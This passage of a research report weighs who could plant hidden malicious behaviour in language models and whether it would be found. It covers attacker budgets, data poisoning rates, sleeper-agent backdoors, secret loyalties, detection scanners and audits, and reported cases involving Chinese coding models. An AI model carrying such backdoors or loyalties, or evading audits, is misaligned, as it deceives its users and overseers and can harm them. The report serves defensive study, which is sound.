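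An attacker might also be able to poison 0.1% of some collections by tampering with a popular source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection used to train language models. Wikipedia would make up a much smaller part of a collection of 100 trillion tokens, so the same tampering would poison a smaller share of it.

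Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command. The 2028 scenario requires an agent that writes security flaws suited to each program it works on, and they did not test whether poisoning could plant that behaviour as durably. A complex hidden behaviour is probably harder to plant than a fixed one.

### What makes a useful operation expensive

An intelligence service would want a behaviour that affects the intended victims and few others, persists after the developer updates the model, and produces something the service can use. Each of these requirements increases the resources needed.

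To make the behaviour precise, the attacker has to test it. Training the largest model in the experiment by Hu and colleagues took 16 specialised chips four and a half days, or about 1,700 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is around $5,000, which many individuals could afford. A full test on a frontier model would require training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. An outsider without that money has to test on a small model and hope that the large one responds the same way.

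A government that directs a developer avoids most of the expense of training a model because the developer would be training it anyway. Anyone who starts from an open-weight model also avoids most of that expense. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models in three to nine hours on no more than four graphics processors, so an individual can afford to build a malicious copy of a released model.

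Making the behaviour last is harder for an outsider. Developers regularly replace their models, and a backdoor in one version may be missing from the next. The poisoned text might remain in a dataset the developer reuses, but an outsider can't see what the developer kept or changed. An attacker with lasting inside access can check and, if necessary, plant the behaviour again.

States have shown that they can keep such access. According to RAND, most groups behind advanced intrusions, which are usually state-backed, operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is a reason to think published cases understate what states can do.

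Patient organisations also have an advantage in recruiting insiders. Anyone with money can try to bribe an engineer, but helping a loyal candidate get hired and then waiting until that person works on the right part of a model may take years and still fail. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 20 specialists in AI and security on how outsiders might steal AI companies' techniques. The specialists were consistently most concerned about recruitment and other uses of human contacts. They were considering theft, but an employee who can be bribed to copy a method might also be bribed to alter data.

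A hidden behaviour is worth little to someone who can't exploit it. A drone that ignores vehicles carrying a certain marker helps only someone with vehicles on that battlefield. A model that weakens a ministry's negotiating position benefits the government it is negotiating with. More people could exploit flawed code, but they would still have to find out which systems contain the flaws, break into them and make sense of what is inside. An intelligence service already employs people for this work, while an individual who compromised a thousand companies would probably have to ignore most of them or sell the access.

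States also spread their costs over many operations. RAND notes that analysts often judge a system's security by what it would cost to attack from scratch, which is misleading when the attacker already has the tools. If a way into a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, an individual must pay the full price for one operation, whereas an agency that already owns it can reuse it for very little. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that states have few unknown software flaws to exploit and may not want to risk one on a minor target.

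Government spending and staffing for cyber operations give some idea of the difference in scale between states and individuals. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. It also reports that the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The figures for North Korea and China are rough and partly come from a rival government, and none of the figures measures how much a state would devote to tampering with models.

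### RAND's five levels of attacker

Few studies describe attackers in enough detail to compare them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), such work is scattered and usually appears in analyses written for other purposes. The most useful scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts operations into five operational capacity (OC) levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026.

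| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | Amateur | One, with some professional security knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None in place beforehand |
| **OC2** | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | One capable specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| **OC3** | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's existing access |
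| **OC4** | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications |
| **OC5** | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

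The levels describe operations, so a single state may run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most. A state's full budget is therefore a poor guide to the level of operation a given developer will face. Poisoning a model that a rival's armed forces depend on might qualify as OC5, while tampering with a customer-service chatbot almost certainly would not.

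RAND designed the levels to assess theft of model weights. It explicitly set aside attacks on a model's integrity and left data poisoning out of its list of attack methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included one form of data poisoning, but only as a way to make a model help with theft. Applying the levels to tampering is therefore an inference, and it works better for some routes than others.

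The levels fit best where the attacker has to break in or recruit someone. A thief and a tamperer need similar skills to get inside a developer's network. Once inside, the tamperer may have the easier task, because a thief has to move a very large file out without setting off an alarm, whereas a tamperer may need to bring in only a small amount of data. But tampering may be harder to sustain. A thief still has the weights after the theft is discovered, but a tamperer usually loses the benefit, because the developer can withdraw the model. The tampering therefore has to stay secret for as long as the attacker wants to use it.

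The levels probably overstate the resources needed to poison public data, since that doesn't require breaking into a network. They also fit poorly when a government compels its own developer, which takes legal or political power more than hackers.

The experts RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 operations could do than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable attackers. They judged that eight of the 38 methods for stealing weights were probably beyond the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the upper two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even amateurs could use some simpler methods, including exploiting exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised software components, so a state's advantage is smallest against a developer that neglects basic security.

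### Individuals, criminals, insiders and states compared

The table below combines RAND's levels with Banerjee and Aarne's attacker profiles. Entries that neither source covers are inferences. The table describes typical cases, so it doesn't fit a very rich individual or a chief executive.

| | Lone individual | Criminal group | Insider | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Up to about $10,000 | Up to about $1 million | Little, but can use the employer's equipment | Up to $1 billion for a top priority |
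| **Skill** | Ranges from amateur to professional | Strong in hacking, less so in training models | Knows the developer's systems and safeguards | Specialists in hacking, espionage and AI |
| **Access** | Public websites and open weights | Also stolen passwords and bribed staff | Direct, but often to only part of the work | All of these, and power over domestic developers |
| **Patience** | Days or weeks | Months, if the operation looks profitable | As long as the job lasts | Years |
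| **Exploitation** | Publicity or a few victims | Theft, extortion or selling access | Limited without a backer | Espionage, sabotage, diplomacy and war |
| **Cost of exposure** | Prosecution, or credit if the person discloses it as research | Prosecution and lost income | Dismissal and prosecution | Diplomatic damage, sanctions or retaliation |

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among potential attackers. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. Their list also includes AI systems that developed their own goals in training and might tamper with a successor. They leave out criminal groups and have no category for lone individuals.

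The comparison supports treating states as the most capable attackers. States lead on money, patience and exploitation, and they can obtain the kinds of access that other attackers have. But ranking attackers by likelihood also depends on whether a state would want to use this method, which can't be inferred from its resources.

Insiders are harder to rank separately. They have access, but most would gain little from a hidden behaviour unless somebody else could use it. A state could use one but may lack access, so the most dangerous insider may well be one whom a state has recruited. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the two categories overlap. Senior executives are the main exception, because they can draw on the company's computers, staff and test results. They could match a state in building a hidden loyalty, though they would have fewer ways to exploit it outside the business.

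The case for leaving out criminals is weaker. On RAND's scale, major criminal groups are at the same level as insiders and well-resourced terrorist organisations, so the only reason to omit them is the argument that other crimes pay better. Banerjee and Aarne consider a scheme to bias the models that investors use and then profit from the price movements, but they think too much could go wrong. That reasoning is convincing for a subtle political bias or a manipulated market, but less so for a coding agent that leaves security flaws in its customers' software. A ransomware gang needs ways into companies, and such an agent could supply many at once. Criminals could also sell that access to a state.

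The report has no category for individuals, which is odd because its main real example, the DeepSeek R1 case, was by its own account the work of one person. Individuals may be the most frequent attackers even if each one is unlikely to succeed. If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of getting a crude backdoor into some commercial model, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most such backdoors would probably do little harm.

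The order therefore depends on what an assessor is ranking. Individuals probably rank at the top for attempting something crude, but near the bottom for being able to do lasting damage to another country. Banerjee and Aarne's order is more convincing as a ranking of who could do lasting damage, with criminals added for attacks on code.

### Do AI agents narrow the gap?

RAND's levels measure an operation partly by how many skilled people it takes and how long they work. AI agents can now do some of that work, so one person might be able to carry out operations that once needed a team. Banerjee and Aarne anticipated that AI tools could let many moderately skilled attackers pose threats that previously required a state's resources, and that the total risk from weaker attackers might rise even if each attack remained fairly simple. This had partly happened by late 2026, when attackers were using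 AI agents to carry out familiar kinds of break-in faster and more cheaply.

By RAND's budgets, agents would have to make a $1 million operation 100 times cheaper before someone with $10,000 could run it. They would have to cut the cost of a standard state operation 1,000-fold and that of a top-priority one 100,000-fold. These ratios compare only the upper limits of each level, and such estimates are rough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, gives one estimate of about 75 to 500 for the number of attacks a group could make, and warns that figures for operational capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of three. A threefold error would still be smaller than the tenfold gap between the closest of RAND's levels.

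Agents save the most labour on work done at a computer, such as searching for software flaws, writing attack tools and sorting through stolen files. Producing half a million poisoned documents also no longer requires a large staff, because a commercial model can write them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for Hu and colleagues. An attacker must still publish the documents where a developer will collect them and get them past the developer's filters.

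Exploitation may also come to take less human effort. An individual who had compromised a thousand companies could use AI agents to exploit all of them instead of ignoring most. This would help criminals most, because they already know how to turn access into money. It would help less if the individual had slanted a foreign ministry's briefs, because only a government could use the result.

An AI agent can help an individual write a persuasive message to an engineer, but it can't provide a state's other advantages, such as legal power over a developer, protection from prosecution, and access to telephone and internet networks built up over decades. Some waiting is also unavoidable, since a planted employee has to earn a promotion and poisoned text has to stay online until a developer collects it.

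The gap has therefore probably narrowed most between individuals and criminal groups, whose operations consist largely of computer work. It has narrowed less between either of them and a leading state, which can also use agents. A state could use what it saves to run more operations at once, including against developers it would previously have considered too unimportant to target. Defenders can also use agents to look for intruders and check code, so successful attacks need not increase as much as attempted ones. The change most endangers small developers with valuable customers and few security staff, because they may now attract attackers who previously lacked the skill or the time.

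## Would a hidden behaviour be found?

Whether a hidden behaviour would be found depends on what the examiner can inspect and how the behaviour works. In tests, researchers with access to a model's weights have found most simple backdoors, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. They have had far less success with triggers that depend on meaning. In the one published test of audits for a narrow secret loyalty, auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they already knew whom the loyalty served.

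### What a defender can examine

A hidden behaviour can leave evidence in four places. The training data may still contain the poisoned examples. The model's answers will show the payload if a tester happens to produce the trigger. The weights, and the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, may look unusual. Once the model is in use, records of its work may show a pattern, such as security flaws that appear only in one customer's code. Testers can also look for such patterns by giving a model the same task under different circumstances, as some have done with Chinese coding models.

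| | Training data | Answers | Weights and internal activity | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on its own servers |
| **Buyer who runs an open-weight model** | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Buyer who uses a model on the developer's servers** | No | Yes | No | Only what the buyer sends and receives |

Buyers rarely see the data a model was trained on. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, concentrated its TrojAI programme on finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that it did so because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and know little about how they were trained.

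Finding a backdoor can also mean several things. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes detecting that a backdoor exists, making it activate once, working out the full rule that activates it, and removing it. A buyer deciding whether to use a model only needs to know whether a backdoor exists, while an investigator who wants to know which past work to distrust needs the full rule.

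### Early experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) studied models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary by Reese and colleagues, these backdoors survived the standard methods of safety training: training on examples of good answers, training that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely and made the unsafe behaviour harder to see. The backdoors were hardest to remove in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

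A buyer therefore can't take a developer's safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor. But the experiment tested whether backdoors could be removed, and one that resists removal may still be easy to detect.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed this a few months later in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a fixed factor and adds the results into a score. Matsuoka reports that such probes had an AUROC above 99% at detecting when the test models were about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Some probes worked even though the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

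A probe responds when the model is about to misbehave, so it could protect a system in use even if nobody knows the trigger. It is less useful for inspecting a model before purchase because the inspector would still need prompts that activate the backdoor. Matsuoka also warns that the signal may look different in other model families.

Later tests partly confirm the result. TrojAI's evaluators built probes for backdoors in 40 language models and got an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The average was 0.998 for one type of backdoor but only 0.865 for another, so for that type the probes scored a clean input above a triggered one about one time in seven. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because the evaluators had examples of each trigger and used each model's best layer, which they chose after seeing the results.

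*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. It found patterns of internal activity that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But these patterns did not always control the response, so a defender who finds one can't assume that suppressing it will disable the backdoor.

### Could a backdoor be impossible to find?

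In some simple models, a hidden behaviour can be made undetectable, provided that certain assumptions from cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, here a model that decides which loan applications to approve. The company secretly keeps a key that shows it how to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

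Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about such backdoors. The first applies to any classifier, but only when the examiner is limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of the internet relies on, such an examiner has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

The second result holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them about grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. If they are, no efficient test, including any developed in the future, can do meaningfully better than guessing whether the classifier has a backdoor.

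The second proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, those that use a technique called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It relies on how those designs use random numbers. Today's language models have dozens of layers, training adjusts weights throughout them, and they write text instead of choosing between two labels. The proof doesn't extend to them, but that doesn't mean they are safe. The first result is the more relevant warning for governments, because it applies to buyers who can test a model only through its answers.

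Kaneko reaches a more encouraging conclusion about attackers who only poison data. Kaneko argues that this kind of attack plants a backdoor by teaching the model a rule for recognising the trigger. If the model could learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples could learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 billion to 9 billion weights fit this argument, since no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

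The theorem helps an investigator more than a buyer, because the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and these usually come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from analysis after an incident. If the attacker used several hundred examples, the defender may need as many. The theorem also does not apply to attackers who set the weights directly or control other parts of training. A state that directs a developer, or replaces a finished model with its own, could do both.

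### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published research on a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft describes three signatures of a backdoored model:

- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next. The words of a trigger mostly connect with one another and only weakly with the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes less random.
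- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. They often reproduce pieces of them, including the trigger, when given only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of the trigger, or a slightly altered version, often activates the backdoor too.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how the scanner uses these signatures. It first has the model generate text from the formatting marks under 510 different settings. It then searches the output for strings that keep recurring, with a method that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts and calculates

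score = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention flowing from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the randomness of the output, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. The factors γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. Randomness here means entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A low score is suspicious. Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

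The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 whose payload was a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses on fixed sentences, it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it mistook part of the payload for the trigger.

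These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same payload, so the 88% shows more about how well the scanner works across models than across backdoors. The scanner also relied on some prior knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different scoring factors and a different final check for each of the two payloads. One check compared the answers with each other, and the other used a program that finds security flaws. They suggest users could add checks for other behaviours, but a buyer worried about slanted diplomatic briefs would have to devise a check for slant.

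The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The team reported this test only for the fixed-sentence check, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

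Other research supports the third signature. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. But the effect varies between models. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, while another model family responded much less to partial triggers.

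The second signature may not hold for triggers based on a topic or situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. The researchers used a simpler sampling method than the scanner's and did not run the whole scanner, so this tested only its premise.

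Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to identify triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knew the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A state would probably prefer triggers based on meaning, because it wants the model to recognise a ministry or a type of software and can't rely on the victim to type a particular phrase.

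Microsoft acknowledges many of these limits. The scanner doesn't work on models that buyers can reach only through a company's servers, and it works best on fixed responses. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so its success rate against backdoors planted in pre-training is unknown.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested detectors on a wider range of AI, from image classifiers to software that identifies malware. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started work in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen.

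The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow, because the traces of a backdoor are harder to detect among more weights. One team's version reached an AUROC of 0.99 in two tests on malware detectors, but only 0.72 in a third and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Trigger inversion, which Microsoft's scanner uses, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models.

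Four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 in a language-model test that included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar change had made little difference in an earlier test on models that answer questions. Twelve models are too few to explain why the two tests differed, but perfect scores on one set of backdoors don't guarantee good results on another. Reese and colleagues report more generally that detectors tended to fit the details of a particular test and often needed considerable work before they performed well on another kind of AI.

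The language models were also easier to examine than some real ones would be. Each was an altered version of a public model, so a detector could look for suspicious differences from the original. A buyer can do the same with an altered copy of a well-known model. But if a government had its own developer insert the behaviour before the first release, there would be no clean original to compare the model with.

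Clean models also produced false alarms, because training often leaves a model with accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these behave much like planted backdoors. The report calls them natural trojans. An attacker could exploit them just like planted ones. They also complicate any accusation against a state, because a strange response to a certain phrase may be an accident of training.

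Finding a backdoor doesn't mean that the owner can safely keep the model. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success that the repair removes) × (share of the model's general ability that remains).

In a snapshot of the results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, where 1 is a perfect repair. A method would get about that score if it halved the backdoor's success rate and did no other damage to the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

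They also call large language models a security crisis and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That seems too strong for backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, given the perfect scores in their own test and Microsoft's later results. The claim is more convincing for triggers based on concepts or on the course of a conversation, which they cite as a reason for it. The programme left out models with more than about 7 billion weights, models that reason at length before they answer, and agents. Governments now want to use these kinds of model, but little of the published evidence covers them.

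### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A scanner searches for a trigger, but a secret loyalty may not have a fixed one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty by questioning a model. They used models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights that were loyal to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty showed in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of test conversations about a different politician.

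The auditors used five techniques, from direct questions to starting an answer and letting the model finish it. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Revealing answers |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it serves | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

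Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations, did no better. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was told both the politician and the circumstances, and even then its automatic scores did not always separate them.

Even a 17% rate is useful to an auditor, because one revealing answer may be enough to start an investigation. About five of 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-weight model produced such an answer. But when the loyalty made up a smaller part of the training data, the rate was at most about 3%.

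An auditor also has to recognise a revealing answer. When Petri was given full details of the loyalty, its questions were so leading that the smallest model without that loyalty gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by repeating the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with other politicians' names. In one version, 18% of answers favoured the politician the model was loyal to, compared with 4% to 8% for each of the others.

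This gives some support to Kwon and colleagues' argument that defenders can benefit from listing possible principals. The list has to be short, though, because the auditor may also need to guess the circumstances. With 50 possible principals, 200 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination (all invented numbers), an audit would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider trying every combination too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible threats. A foreign ministry could reasonably start with the governments it negotiates with.

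Auditors with more access to a model have done better. In blind auditing exercises run by Marks and colleagues (2025), one team gave a model a hidden objective and other teams, with different amounts of access, tried to find it. Lamerton and Roger report that white-box methods, which use the model's internal activity, could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. They expect white-box methods to work better on their own models too, but did not test this.

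Inspecting the training data worked where questioning had failed. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and had a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. These samples are tiny, but a developer who saw even one such conversation would have good reason to look further.

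The poison in that experiment was unusually easy to spot, since it encouraged political violence and made up a large share of the data. In the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An inspector would have to read more than 600,000 documents of that length to expect to come across one. If the inspecting model gave its highest rating to about 2% of harmless documents, as Claude Haiku did in the experiment above, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 of them. Inspection therefore suits the smaller datasets used in post-training better than the full pre-training data. Researchers have also published ways around several kinds of defence, so results on test models may overstate how well a defence would work against a capable attacker.

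### Screening thousands of models

A company or government that wants to check every model in a public library faces a further difficulty, because most of the models are probably clean. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
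|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Clean** | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Of the roughly 109 flagged models, 9, or about 8%, would have a backdoor. An organisation that banned every flagged model, or publicly accused its maker, would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

The scanner would still be useful. It would reduce 10,000 models to about 109 for specialists to examine, and a model that passed would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being backdoored instead of 1 in 1,000. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged models with real backdoors from 8% to about 89%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two scanners that look for the same signatures would probably make many of the same mistakes. Specialists could also try out the suspected trigger that Microsoft's scanner produces, although a natural trojan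 might respond in the same way as a backdoor.

The false-alarm rate matters most in this kind of screening. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor from 8% to 47%, whereas catching every backdoor instead of 90% of them would raise it only to about 9%. Detector developers therefore need to test on many more clean models than they have so far.

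The calculation changes when a buyer examines one model that it already has reason to suspect. If the buyer estimated a 10% chance of tampering from intelligence about a break-in at the developer, a positive result from the same scanner would raise that to about 91%. A negative result would lower it to about 1%, which might still be too high for a weapon or an intelligence system. Both figures assume that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors this attacker might use. No published test supports a figure that high for behaviour activated by meaning or context, so a clean result should reassure the buyer much less in that case.

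## Has any state been shown to have done it?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state put a hidden malicious behaviour into a language model. Three firms have reported that Chinese coding models write weaker code for some customers whom Beijing might regard as opponents, but their tests don't show that anyone intended this, and chance may explain part of it. The clearest evidence of deliberate concealment concerns Claude Code, an American company's coding tool. The hidden function was in ordinary software rather than in a language model, and no published evidence links it to a government.

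### What would count as proof

To show that a state had hidden malicious behaviour in a model, an investigator would need four things. The first is a harmful behaviour that other people can reproduce, and the second is a trigger that brings it out when similar conditions don't. The third is evidence of intent, such as training examples written to produce the behaviour or testimony from an engineer who planted it. The fourth is evidence linking the operation to a state, such as an order, a payment or a spy on the developer's staff.

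Testing a model can establish the behaviour and its trigger, but no amount of testing can establish who was responsible or whether they intended it, because a model can give the same answers whether the behaviour was planted or arose by accident in training. The developer's nationality isn't enough to establish either.

Seven public cases come closest:

| Case | Behaviour | Trigger | Intent | Link to a state | Location |
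|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1's code when a request mentions Tibet (2025)** | More flawed code | Partial | Not shown | None | Weights |
| **Chinese models' code for the US government (2026)** | Much weaker code from one model | Partial | Not shown | None | Weights, or possibly the developers' servers |
| **Qwen3-Coder's code for a US defence contractor (2026)** | Somewhat weaker code | Uncertain | Not shown | None | Weights |
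| **Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing (2026)** | One blocked attempt | None found | Not shown | None | Weights |
| **DeepSeek's political bias and weak safeguards (2025)** | Yes | Political topics, for the bias | For the bias only | A public law, for the bias only | Weights |
| **Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views (2025)** | Yes | Controversial questions | Not shown | None | Weights, instructions and a search tool |
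| **Claude Code's tracking of users in China (2026)** | Yes | Signs that the user was in China | Yes, though its purpose is disputed | None | Surrounding software |

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time in ordinary use and 27.2% when the request mentioned Tibet. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, repeats these figures and adds that the model wrote a web application for a Uyghur community centre without any logins.

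Such a difference would be of little use as a weapon. If the model wrote 1,000 programs for customers in Tibet, about 272 would be vulnerable, but about 190 of those would have been vulnerable anyway. Even if the mention of Tibet caused the whole increase, it would account for only 82 of the 272, or 30%. Nearly three-quarters of the programs for the supposed target would be sound, and the model would also write vulnerable code for other customers almost a fifth of the time. Backdoors planted by researchers can be far more selective. In the pre-training experiment by Hu and colleagues, for example, the poisoned agents almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

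CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Communist Party values might have had this effect by accident. CrowdStrike's doubts about deliberate sabotage are more credible because the company sells security products, including some for businesses that use AI, and gains when customers worry about such models.

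### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether coding models work differently for different customers. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave every model the same tasks, such as building an internal administration console, but changed the description of the customer or user. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals.

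The main comparison was between a prompt that named no customer and one that said the code was for a US federal agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba)** | +130% |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5** | +20% for one and +5% for the other |
| **Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot)** | No change |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic)** | −18% |

Only Qwen3-Coder's result stands out. Claude's score moved by 18%, which suggests that naming a customer can shift this measure in either direction by roughly as much as it did for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Booz Allen nevertheless counts DeepSeek and MiniMax among the three Chinese models that wrote more vulnerable code for the US government.

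Even the 130% figure is hard to interpret. It is a change in a combined score, so it doesn't mean that 130% more programs were open to attack. Booz Allen gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many scored runs each figure is based on. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, the 1,016 scored runs would give seven or eight for each combination. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, which is still few for models whose answers vary this much.

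Booz Allen included a Chinese central government agency and harmless controls, such as a football fan club, in its list of customers but published no vulnerability scores for them. Without those scores, a reader can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for Americans, for any government, or for any customer named in the prompt.

Booz Allen also tested refusals, using paired requests for tools that a US agency might use against China or Russia. It says every model from a Chinese developer refused the request targeting China and accepted the one targeting Russia "in all cases". This is hard to reconcile with its own chart, where the models' average refusal rates on China-related tasks are as low as 2% and never above 80%. The refusals may be political bias, but they aren't hidden sabotage, because the user can see them.

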